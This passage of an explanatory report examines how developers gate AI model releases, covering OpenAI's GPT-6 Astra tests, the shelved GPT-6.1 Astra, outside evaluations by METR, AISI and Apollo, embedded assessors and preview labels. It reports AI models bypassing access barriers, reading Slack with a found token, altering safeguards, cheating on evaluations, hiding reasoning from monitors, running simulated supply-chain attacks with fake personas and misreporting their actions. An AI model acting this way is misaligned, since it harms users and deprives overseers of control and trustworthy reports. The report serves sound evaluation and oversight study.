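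The honeypot and automatic-reviewer tests, in which Astra made no forbidden attempts, were its best results. Others were less clean.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, under the default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

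In the first test, the model met an obstacle during office work, such as an "access denied" message, and failed if it looked for a way around it. Astra still failed in almost one in five cases. OpenAI says that most of the situations were low-stakes and that its production safeguards would probably have stopped many of the attempted workarounds.

The replayed tasks are the closest of the three to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and had both models continue from there while a simulator supplied the results of their actions. A monitor gave Astra 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret token in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without the user's permission. In another, it altered a safeguard to deploy unreviewed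 code. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than the older model, even though its total was lower.

At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from customers' tasks, so the figure is better for comparing the models than for predicting harm. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, though the exclusion would miss cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

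### The remaining risk, and who accepted it

Astra behaved better than its predecessor in these tests but was harder to monitor. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their private reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide a plan from anyone reading it. Astra's reasoning was also often shorter, and it contained less evidence of misbehaviour when Astra did misbehave. In sabotage tests, where OpenAI told Astra to hide its actions, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that would have summoned the security team.

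OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that the evasion had mostly happened when the model was told to do it, and that good behaviour matters more than monitoring. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI judged behaviour in the replayed tasks partly by reading the model's reasoning, so its evidence of good behaviour depends partly on monitoring. If that reasoning becomes less informative, a fall in the number of flags becomes harder to interpret. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment, but it did not say where the limit is.

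Several gaps remained at release:

- OpenAI had noticed in internal use that agents working for the same user communicated with one another, but none of its published measurements covered this.
- The honeypot test used two planted services, which OpenAI itself calls limited evidence about other tasks.
- The monitor for unauthorised actions does not cover the Chat Completions API, one of the ways for customers' programs to call Astra. OpenAI's reason is that the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.
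- For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation.

The monitor also runs alongside the model instead of approving each action in advance, so harm can occur before it reacts. In the September training incident, for example, an agent reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later.

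OpenAI collected its evidence on safeguards in an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The system card is a public summary that leaves out details an attacker could use. It shows which bodies took part, but they applied a standard with no numerical threshold, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The forum post had already criticized the framework itself for leaving it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

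Outsiders also had little time to object. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the safeguards were good enough, and published the detailed evidence two days later, on the day of release. On September 9 it added warnings to the card about how far the alignment results could be trusted, and on September 22 it added results from updated versions of several tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's honeypot rate went from 55.4% to 59.6%, while Astra's stayed at zero. None of these changes looks large enough to reverse the decision, but anyone auditing it would need the September 3 version of the card.

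### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28 it said it had shelved the release. Headlines called the decision a pause, a shelving or a cancellation. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards.

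Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model carried on without checking back for instructions, and in some it gave an inaccurate account of its actions. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor by OpenAI's own measure.

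These are failures of behaviour, whereas the Preparedness Framework's thresholds are levels of ability. GPT-6.1 Astra could have had the same cyber skills as GPT-6 Astra and still failed. The framework covers behaviour indirectly, because OpenAI counts alignment among the safeguards that a Critical model needs. The reports don't make clear whether OpenAI applied that requirement or a separate standard for its products.

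There is also no sign that OpenAI had published the bar. The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives scores for deception and for respecting restrictions, but readers can only guess whether a successor must do at least as well. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A rule against losing ground on any safety measure would have made that trade-off simple. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests that the model came close, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close without a score and a pass mark.

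OpenAI was probably right to hold the model back, though doing so was a sacrifice for a company about to host its annual developer conference. The missing pass mark will matter more if OpenAI later releases a revised version. Outsiders could then tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had changed the pass mark only if it published both sets of results and the rule it had applied to each.

### When developers can rewrite their own rules

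The main objection to all three frameworks is that the developer writes the rule, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has passed, and can change the rule when it becomes inconvenient. The people who make the final decision also lead a company that earns money from the release.

Critics' best example is Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite, which dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

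Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and those who stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also argued that some of the strongest protections work only if the whole industry adopts them, so it separated what it would do alone from what it thought every developer should do.

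The argument about competitors has some merit for dangers that the leading company is also creating, because a pause by the second-placed company does little to reduce them. It is much weaker for dangers that come from a company's own model, such as theft of its weights or an agent escaping from a test, because pausing removes those whatever competitors do. The condition is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic would have to judge its own lead over competitors whose best models may be unreleased, when it had strong commercial reasons to find that the lead was small.

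Anthropic's general releases were on hold again by November, though no pledge required this. OpenAI kept its rule and delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards required under that rule. Companies can evidently stop with or without a written promise. A promise is still useful because customers, governments and rivals can plan around it, and because a company that breaks it has to explain why. It loses much of that value if the company can revise it before doing something it would have prohibited.

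OpenAI came close to this problem in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, describes how the company slowed its work as Astra approached the Critical threshold. At the time, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contained the threshold, and Astra's classification was still two weeks away. OpenAI kept the old definition for Astra, but its public statements had not committed it to doing so. Developers could remove doubt about which definition applies by committing to judge each model under the framework in force when its testing began.

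## Independent evaluation, and whether it applies to the released version

Independent evaluation is testing by an outside body that reaches its own conclusions. It partly answers the objection that developers write their own rules and run their own tests. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. An outside result can support a release only if it applies to the model customers will get and arrives while the developer can still act on it. Evaluators can't guarantee either condition, because the developer controls the model and the launch date.

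### What an outside evaluator needs

An evaluator first needs to know which artifact it is testing. Most evaluators reach a model through an API and, like customers, can't hash its files. The developer could give them the root hash to print in their report, then publish the root hash of the released version for comparison.

The right kind of access depends on the question.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
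|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the product treats an ordinary customer | Abilities that refusals and classifiers conceal |
| Safeguards off | What the model can do, and what it tries to do | How often the finished product would stop it |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model cheats, holds back or suspects a test | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Weights | How the model behaves after further training, and what happens inside it | How the developer uses it |
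| Staff and internal records | Whether the developer's account of training and incidents is accurate | Whatever nobody recorded or mentions |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving testers early checkpoints, versions with fewer protections and, in some cases, the model's reasoning. OpenAI also wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if an attacker trained it further. Few outsiders have the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it, asked outsiders to review the method and results, and changed the training process after their comments. A review like this can reveal a badly designed experiment, but it is less likely than a second experiment to reveal a wrong result.

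Evaluators also need time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra before launch, and had fast access to a checkpoint with visible reasoning on only two of them. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

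Contracts partly determine what outside testers can publish. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, testers must get the company's written approval before publishing. Findings about "non-public models" are confidential, and the definition includes any version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date. Read literally, that covers an early checkpoint that is never released, even after customers have received a closely related version. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

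OpenAI also offers to pay its outside assessors, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. An assessor might still soften a report to be invited back. The neutral board that Stanford researchers proposed for choosing testers would reduce that pressure.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had good access for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer restrictions), the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR (2026) still could not produce a reliable measurement, because the model cheated too often.

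METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

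Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, or the value of t at which its chance of success is one half, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its estimated horizon depends heavily on a small number of long ones.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

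| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

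None of these treatments produces the number a gate needs. Counting every cheat as a failure could make the model look too weak, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting every cheat as a success credits it with work it didn't do. Someone deciding whether the model is dangerous would normally look at the highest plausible figure, but 270 hours is far beyond the longest tasks in the test. METR said none of the three was a robust measurement.

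It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible but less independent than the testing, because it rests partly on the developer's data.

Cheating also occurs in other models and on other evaluators' tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator should publish the wording along with the score.

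METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these problems and OpenAI reported them, the monitoring would probably catch more serious ones too. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra raises this concern because it received fewer misconduct flags than GPT-5.6 Sol and its reasoning revealed less. This doesn't show that Astra was hiding anything, and METR says an ordinary pre-release test couldn't settle the question, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

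OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI built a new test to see whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack without being asked. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target uses, so that the target installs the malicious code itself. AISI based the test on recent cases in which AI agents had attacked real open-source projects.

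Each run gave Astra a hard cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach any real systems, because another AI model made up the responses to its tool calls. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented people to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source projects.

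These results, which AISI published on September 28, seem to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but both could be right. OpenAI's honeypot gave the model two services to attack, while AISI's simulation gave it a whole internet. Completing an attack also takes skill, so Astra may have completed more attacks partly because it is more capable, not only because it is more willing. Still, someone who had read only OpenAI's tests would have expected the newer model to do better here, and it did much worse. Finding such cases is one of the best reasons to have outsiders design their own tests.

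The wording of the task made a large difference in earlier AISI results included in OpenAI's system card, published on September 3. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

The 95% interval around the 12% figure is about 9% to 15%, so chance can't explain the gap between it and the 29.2% figure if both came from the same test. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure may come from different scenarios or a different way of counting. Anyone citing either figure should give its date.

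Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Companies that let agents work overnight could easily create the same situation, so their automatic replies should refuse permission by default.

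The main doubt about AISI's result is that Astra often suspected a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence about real use. AISI responds that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. AISI also found that, in one of its own cyber evaluations, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took the other two. Astra wasn't involved, but the incident shows that this kind of behaviour can happen outside a simulation.

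The 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often the released product attacks anyone. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, and AISI had turned the classifiers off. To estimate the rate for customers, evaluators would need to repeat the scenarios with every production safeguard running:

rate in the product = rate of attempted attacks × share that the safeguards miss

If the safeguards missed a hypothetical 1 in 20 attacks, a 29.2% rate would fall to about 1.5%, assuming that a blocked model doesn't try another route. The rate might be closer to AISI's figure for approved security professionals with looser cyber restrictions. AISI suggested that users might also need sandboxing and monitoring, and warned that both could become less reliable as models improve.

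OpenAI had AISI's early counts in time to publish them on launch day, so the counts could in principle have affected its decision to release the model. The fuller results arrived more than three weeks after the rollout began, too late to prevent the release, though they could still have justified tighter safeguards or a withdrawal.

### Which version did they test?

Descriptions of the tested version vary in precision. METR tested the "final checkpoint" of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, so readers don't know what OpenAI changed afterwards or who decided that the version was representative. The security company Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" against 1,810 attempts to hijack an agent through text planted in its tools or files, and estimated that an attacker given 15 tries would succeed 8.5% of the time. AISI said it tested a "pre-release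 snapshot" of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. OpenAI's summary of AISI's Astra test doesn't specify a checkpoint.

The older model in a comparison can also change. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. The GPT-5.6 Sol in the card's tables may therefore differ from the one METR tested in June, despite having the same name.

In December, AISI published another result that raised the same problem. It had asked models to take control of the research systems in Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 attempts, although AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished.

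OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter cyber safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary customer could repeat the attack, but it does little to rebut the finding about the model's ability, because new safeguards don't remove that ability. Someone who stole the weights, or a customer with a working jailbreak, might still be able to use it.

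An evaluation's result depends on the test setup as much as on the checkpoint. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had no security staff watching, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI calls the results a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, but that minimum applies to this network, and a company with an alert security team might stop the same model.

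These tests also take a long time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, so a team with three days of access could not complete two consecutive runs of that length. It would have to run several at once, with no time to repeat them if they revealed a mistake in the setup. TRT Haber reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before AISI published its findings.

### When a changed model needs new tests

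Developers may edit a system prompt in an afternoon, so requiring a full new evaluation after every change would be safe but unworkable. METR outlined a more practical rule in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already assessed GPT-5 and predicted that further small improvements to similar models would be low-risk. It accepted the new model as one of those improvements because it saw no risk-critical changes in the model's affordances (what it can reach and do), its architecture, or what its training rewarded. METR also measured the new model's time horizon, at 2 hours and 42 minutes, to check that it was on the expected trend.

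The part about training rewards is especially useful. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, though it might have looked minor from outside. Under a rule like METR's, that change would be a reason to retest the model's behaviour. But outsiders usually learn about such changes only if the developer tells them.

A finding that a model can do something dangerous usually stays valid longer than a finding that it can't, because most later changes are meant to make the model more capable.

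| Change after the evaluation | Results that lapse | Results that may still be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Rates of refusal and misconduct, and findings that the model can't do something | Findings that it can, unless the training aimed to remove the ability |
| New safeguards | Results for the complete product, including false refusals | Abilities measured with safeguards off |
| Longer context | Failures on long tasks, and resistance to long jailbreak attempts | Results on short tasks |
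| New tools | Limits on what the model can do, and its conduct with tools it didn't have | Results on questions that need no tools |
| Quantization | Exact refusal and error rates, and narrow passes | Large failures and clear abilities, after a quick check |

A larger computing budget belongs on the same list, even though it doesn't change any files. AISI has found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Failures under a small budget are therefore weak evidence about a product that runs with a larger one.

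The retailer could apply the same reasoning to version 12. Suppose an outside firm has tested the model's advice on refunds, and the retailer then lets the model issue them. The firm's results on advice still hold if nothing else has changed, but they don't show whether the model would pay the wrong person. The firm needs to test only how the model issues refunds and any advice that the refund tool's instructions might affect.

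A developer could make this routine by sending evaluators a list of changes with every new version and letting them rerun a small set of tests. If the results differed greatly from the earlier ones, the evaluators would run a full evaluation. They should decide in advance how large a difference requires one, because after a bad result the developer has an incentive to call the difference small.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

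An evaluator working inside the company could check many of these things directly, including which checkpoint the company shipped. Anthropic had promised to embed evaluators with employee-like access, and in September 2026 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on their task, assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers.

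| Assessor | Task | Duration | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview and can redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not reported | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
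| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not reported | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's task has the clearest design. thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will examine in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One clear counterexample could disprove any of the last three. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies, and it has access to checkpoints and monitoring records.

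Critics mostly object that this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably discourage employees with complaints about the company from contacting Apollo.

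Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. All three raised similar concerns. They know the subject well, and Korbak had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. However, all three are in dispute with their former employer.

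Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, cites a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but he welcomes the agreements as a first step and thinks OpenAI chose good partners.

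OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request an official statement about things they learn informally. Apollo needs such a statement, or independent proof, before it publishes anything based on a conversation with staff. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

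The new terms improve on those of an earlier trial. From July 21 to August 11, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked under escort on company devices and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. Under the new terms, Apollo can at least explain how a redaction affects its findings, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a result is unfavourable.

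The trial also covered only the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI later said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Their report is therefore good evidence that the earlier system had flaws, but it doesn't show that the updated system is free of them. The evaluators could have tested the fixes in a return visit of a few days.

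The first assessments focus on training and internal use and produce reports, so even with complete access they would not decide whether OpenAI may release a model. Transluce's planned second study comes closest to a release gate, because it would examine how test results influence release decisions. To make an assessment part of a gate, OpenAI would have to commit to waiting for it and say beforehand which findings would stop the release.

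### How Anthropic's programme compares

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did, and its promise was broader than the access OpenAI later granted. Anthropic had already let in an outside tester before making that promise. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he spent three weeks inside the company, imagining himself as an evil Claude and looking for ways to start an unauthorised copy of the model without being caught. An evaluator with only API access would find it hard to see the company's defences as an attacker would, however long that access lasted.

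This exercise contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which private information METR could publish.

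METR assessed the companies as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each launch. This partly avoids the version problem, because METR can examine a company's strongest model even if it is never released. But a company could train and release a model between reviews. Regular company reviews and tests of each release would each cover what the other misses, provided that the two teams can share their findings.

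The three-week attack on Anthropic's defences and the four-month study of OpenAI's models addressed different questions, so their lengths alone don't show which company is more open. A fair comparison would check both Anthropic's terms and Apollo's for who chooses the questions, which staff and messages the evaluators can reach, and what they may publish if the company objects.

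## Public previews and the move to general availability

Even a good team of evaluators tries a model in far fewer situations than its customers will. Developers therefore often let outsiders use a hosted model under a warning label, such as "preview", before they support it as a finished product. These labels mostly describe how stable the model is and how much notice customers will get before the developer withdraws it, though people can mistake them for statements about safety.

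### What the labels promise

The French developer Mistral defines its release stages unusually clearly in its *Model lifecycle policy*. The first stage is Labs, where models are experimental and free, but users can't opt out of data collection. Public Preview models are "near-final" and cost the same as finished ones. Mistral may make unannounced updates at both stages, and a preview may never reach general availability. Mistral promises not to make unannounced updates to generally available models.

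OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring most generally available models, but may give only about two weeks for a preview. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten either period.

In documentation from 2025, Google warned that it could swap one experimental model for another without notice. Its previews can also close on short notice. On February 26, 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would shut down on March 9, 11 days later. Google then pointed the old name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so requests that still used it went to the newer model.

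Anthropic's *Model deprecations* has no preview stage and does not define "research preview." According to a personal wiki by spinchange, Anthropic used that term for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered by invitation for defensive cybersecurity. In the policy, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring "publicly released" models and lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after launch. These dates apply only to platforms Anthropic operates, because partners such as Amazon Bedrock set their own.

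"Alpha" is an older software term for an early test version. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral don't define it, so a customer who sees the word has to ask what it means.

| Label | Who gets access | Can the model change? | Notice before retirement | Production use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, experimental (2025) | All API users | Yes, without notice | None promised | No |
| OpenAI, preview | Depends on the model | Not specified | As little as two weeks | Not for critical work, unless the customer can migrate fast |
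| OpenAI, general availability | API customers | Not specified | Six months, or three for specialised variants | Yes |
| Anthropic, publicly released | API customers | Not specified | 60 days | Yes |
| Mistral, Labs | API users | Yes, silently | One month | Not recommended |
| Mistral, Public Preview | API customers | Yes, silently | One month | No explicit rule |
| Mistral, general availability | API customers | Not silently | Six months | Yes |

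The OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral policies don't name any safety test that a model must pass to become generally available. They don't guarantee uptime either, so customers who need that have to check their contracts. A preview could have had months of safety testing or almost none, and customers can find out only from other documents, such as a system card.

Providers don't always seem to keep to their notice periods. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026, that GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, giving three months' notice instead of six. A complaint about the missing notice appeared on OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI's exception for safety or compliance might apply, but its list of retirements doesn't include a reason. Mistral's *Changelog* lists OCR 4.0, a document-reading model, as deprecated on September 29 and retired the next day, although the shortest notice period in Mistral's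 policy is a month. Mistral may have warned customers some other way.

A customer who calls a generally available model through an alias can also receive unannounced changes. Mistral's "latest" aliases switch automatically when a newer model becomes generally available, which can change both the answers and the price. Mistral recommends using a full version number instead. If the retailer built a service on a hosted model, it should do that and keep its test questions ready, since 11 days is little time to choose and test a replacement.

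### What a preview is for, and when it should end

Developers use previews to find faults, to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get access to a powerful model, and to limit a risky model to vetted users. A preview can serve more than one purpose, but each purpose needs its own measurements and its own condition for ending the preview.

| Purpose | What to measure | Result that should end the preview |
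|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | How often reports reveal a new kind of fault in one fixed version | New serious faults become rare, or remain so common that the developer withdraws the model |
| Giving defenders time | How many vulnerable systems still lack a fix | The number falls below a set level, or attackers get a similar tool elsewhere |
| Limiting access to vetted users | Misuse by approved accounts, and how well safeguards work against strangers | Safeguards work without vetting, or misuse justifies closing access |

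Suppose the retailer offers version 12 to customers who agree to try a preview, and they send in 200 fault reports. Most describe problems the team already knows about, but 14 describe a kind of fault that nobody else reported. A standard estimate, called Good-Turing, gives:

chance that the next report reveals a new kind of fault ≈ kinds reported exactly once / total reports

In this example, the estimate is 14/200, or 7%. The retailer might end the preview when the estimate falls below 2% and no serious fault remains open. The estimate assumes that later customers will use the model much as earlier ones did, and it covers only faults that people notice. A customer who gets confident but wrong refund advice may not complain, so staff should also read a sample of conversations.

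The count has to start again whenever the team changes the model, so silent updates are a problem. Silent updates let a developer fix a fault quickly, but reports from a month of preview may then describe several different models. A developer can avoid this by recording which version each report describes and leaving the last version unchanged long enough to test it.

If the purpose is to give defenders time, the model could work perfectly and the preview should still continue, because what matters is how many people have installed the fixes. For example, suppose half of the remaining vulnerable systems get a fix every 30 days. After t days, the share still exposed is:

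share exposed = 2^(−t/30)

The unpatched share is about 59% after 23 days and 12.5% after 90 days. The 30-day half-life is invented, and real owners patch at very different speeds. Some never will, so waiting for the share to reach zero would mean waiting forever. But a developer who only sets a date can't tell whether the delay has helped much.

A developer may never need to open a model to unvetted users. If no safeguard can make that acceptable, the developer could keep the model as a supported product for approved customers, though calling it a preview would then be misleading. Replacing such a model can be complicated. In its list of retirements, OpenAI recommended replacing gpt-5.5-cyber-preview with "the most capable cyber model available to you", so the right replacement depends on each customer's approval. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two access tiers for approved defenders, which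 the company also used to restrict Astra's cyber functions.

### Was the final model the one people had previewed?

Anthropic never moved Mythos Preview to general availability. It deprecated the model on June 9, 2026, the day it launched the successors Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 was open only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

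Experience with Mythos Preview could help Anthropic decide what to test in its successors, but it couldn't replace those tests. Anthropic dropped the word "preview" from the name of Mythos 5 and gave the model an earliest retirement date of June 2027, but still restricted it to approved customers. Mythos Preview still had no retirement date at the end of November, more than five months after Anthropic deprecated it.

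Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 to developers on October 6, 2026, and planned to publish the weights on October 27. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reported that reinforcement learning would continue in the meantime, so the previewed version was not quite the final one. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights came out on October 29, two days after the planned date but within the end-of-month deadline that Mistral had also promised.

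Mistral offered two APIs during those 23 days, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. It monitored use of the public one and automatically blocked malicious requests, while security companies and state authorities could use the private one to test the model's cyber abilities more deeply. Clubic says that partners would get a less restricted version. Neither API produced results for the exact weights that people could download on October 29, unless Mistral repeated the tests on the final checkpoint.

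Reports in early October said the model had 49 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token), but the model card for the published weights lists about 52 billion. The difference may only be in how the parameters were counted.

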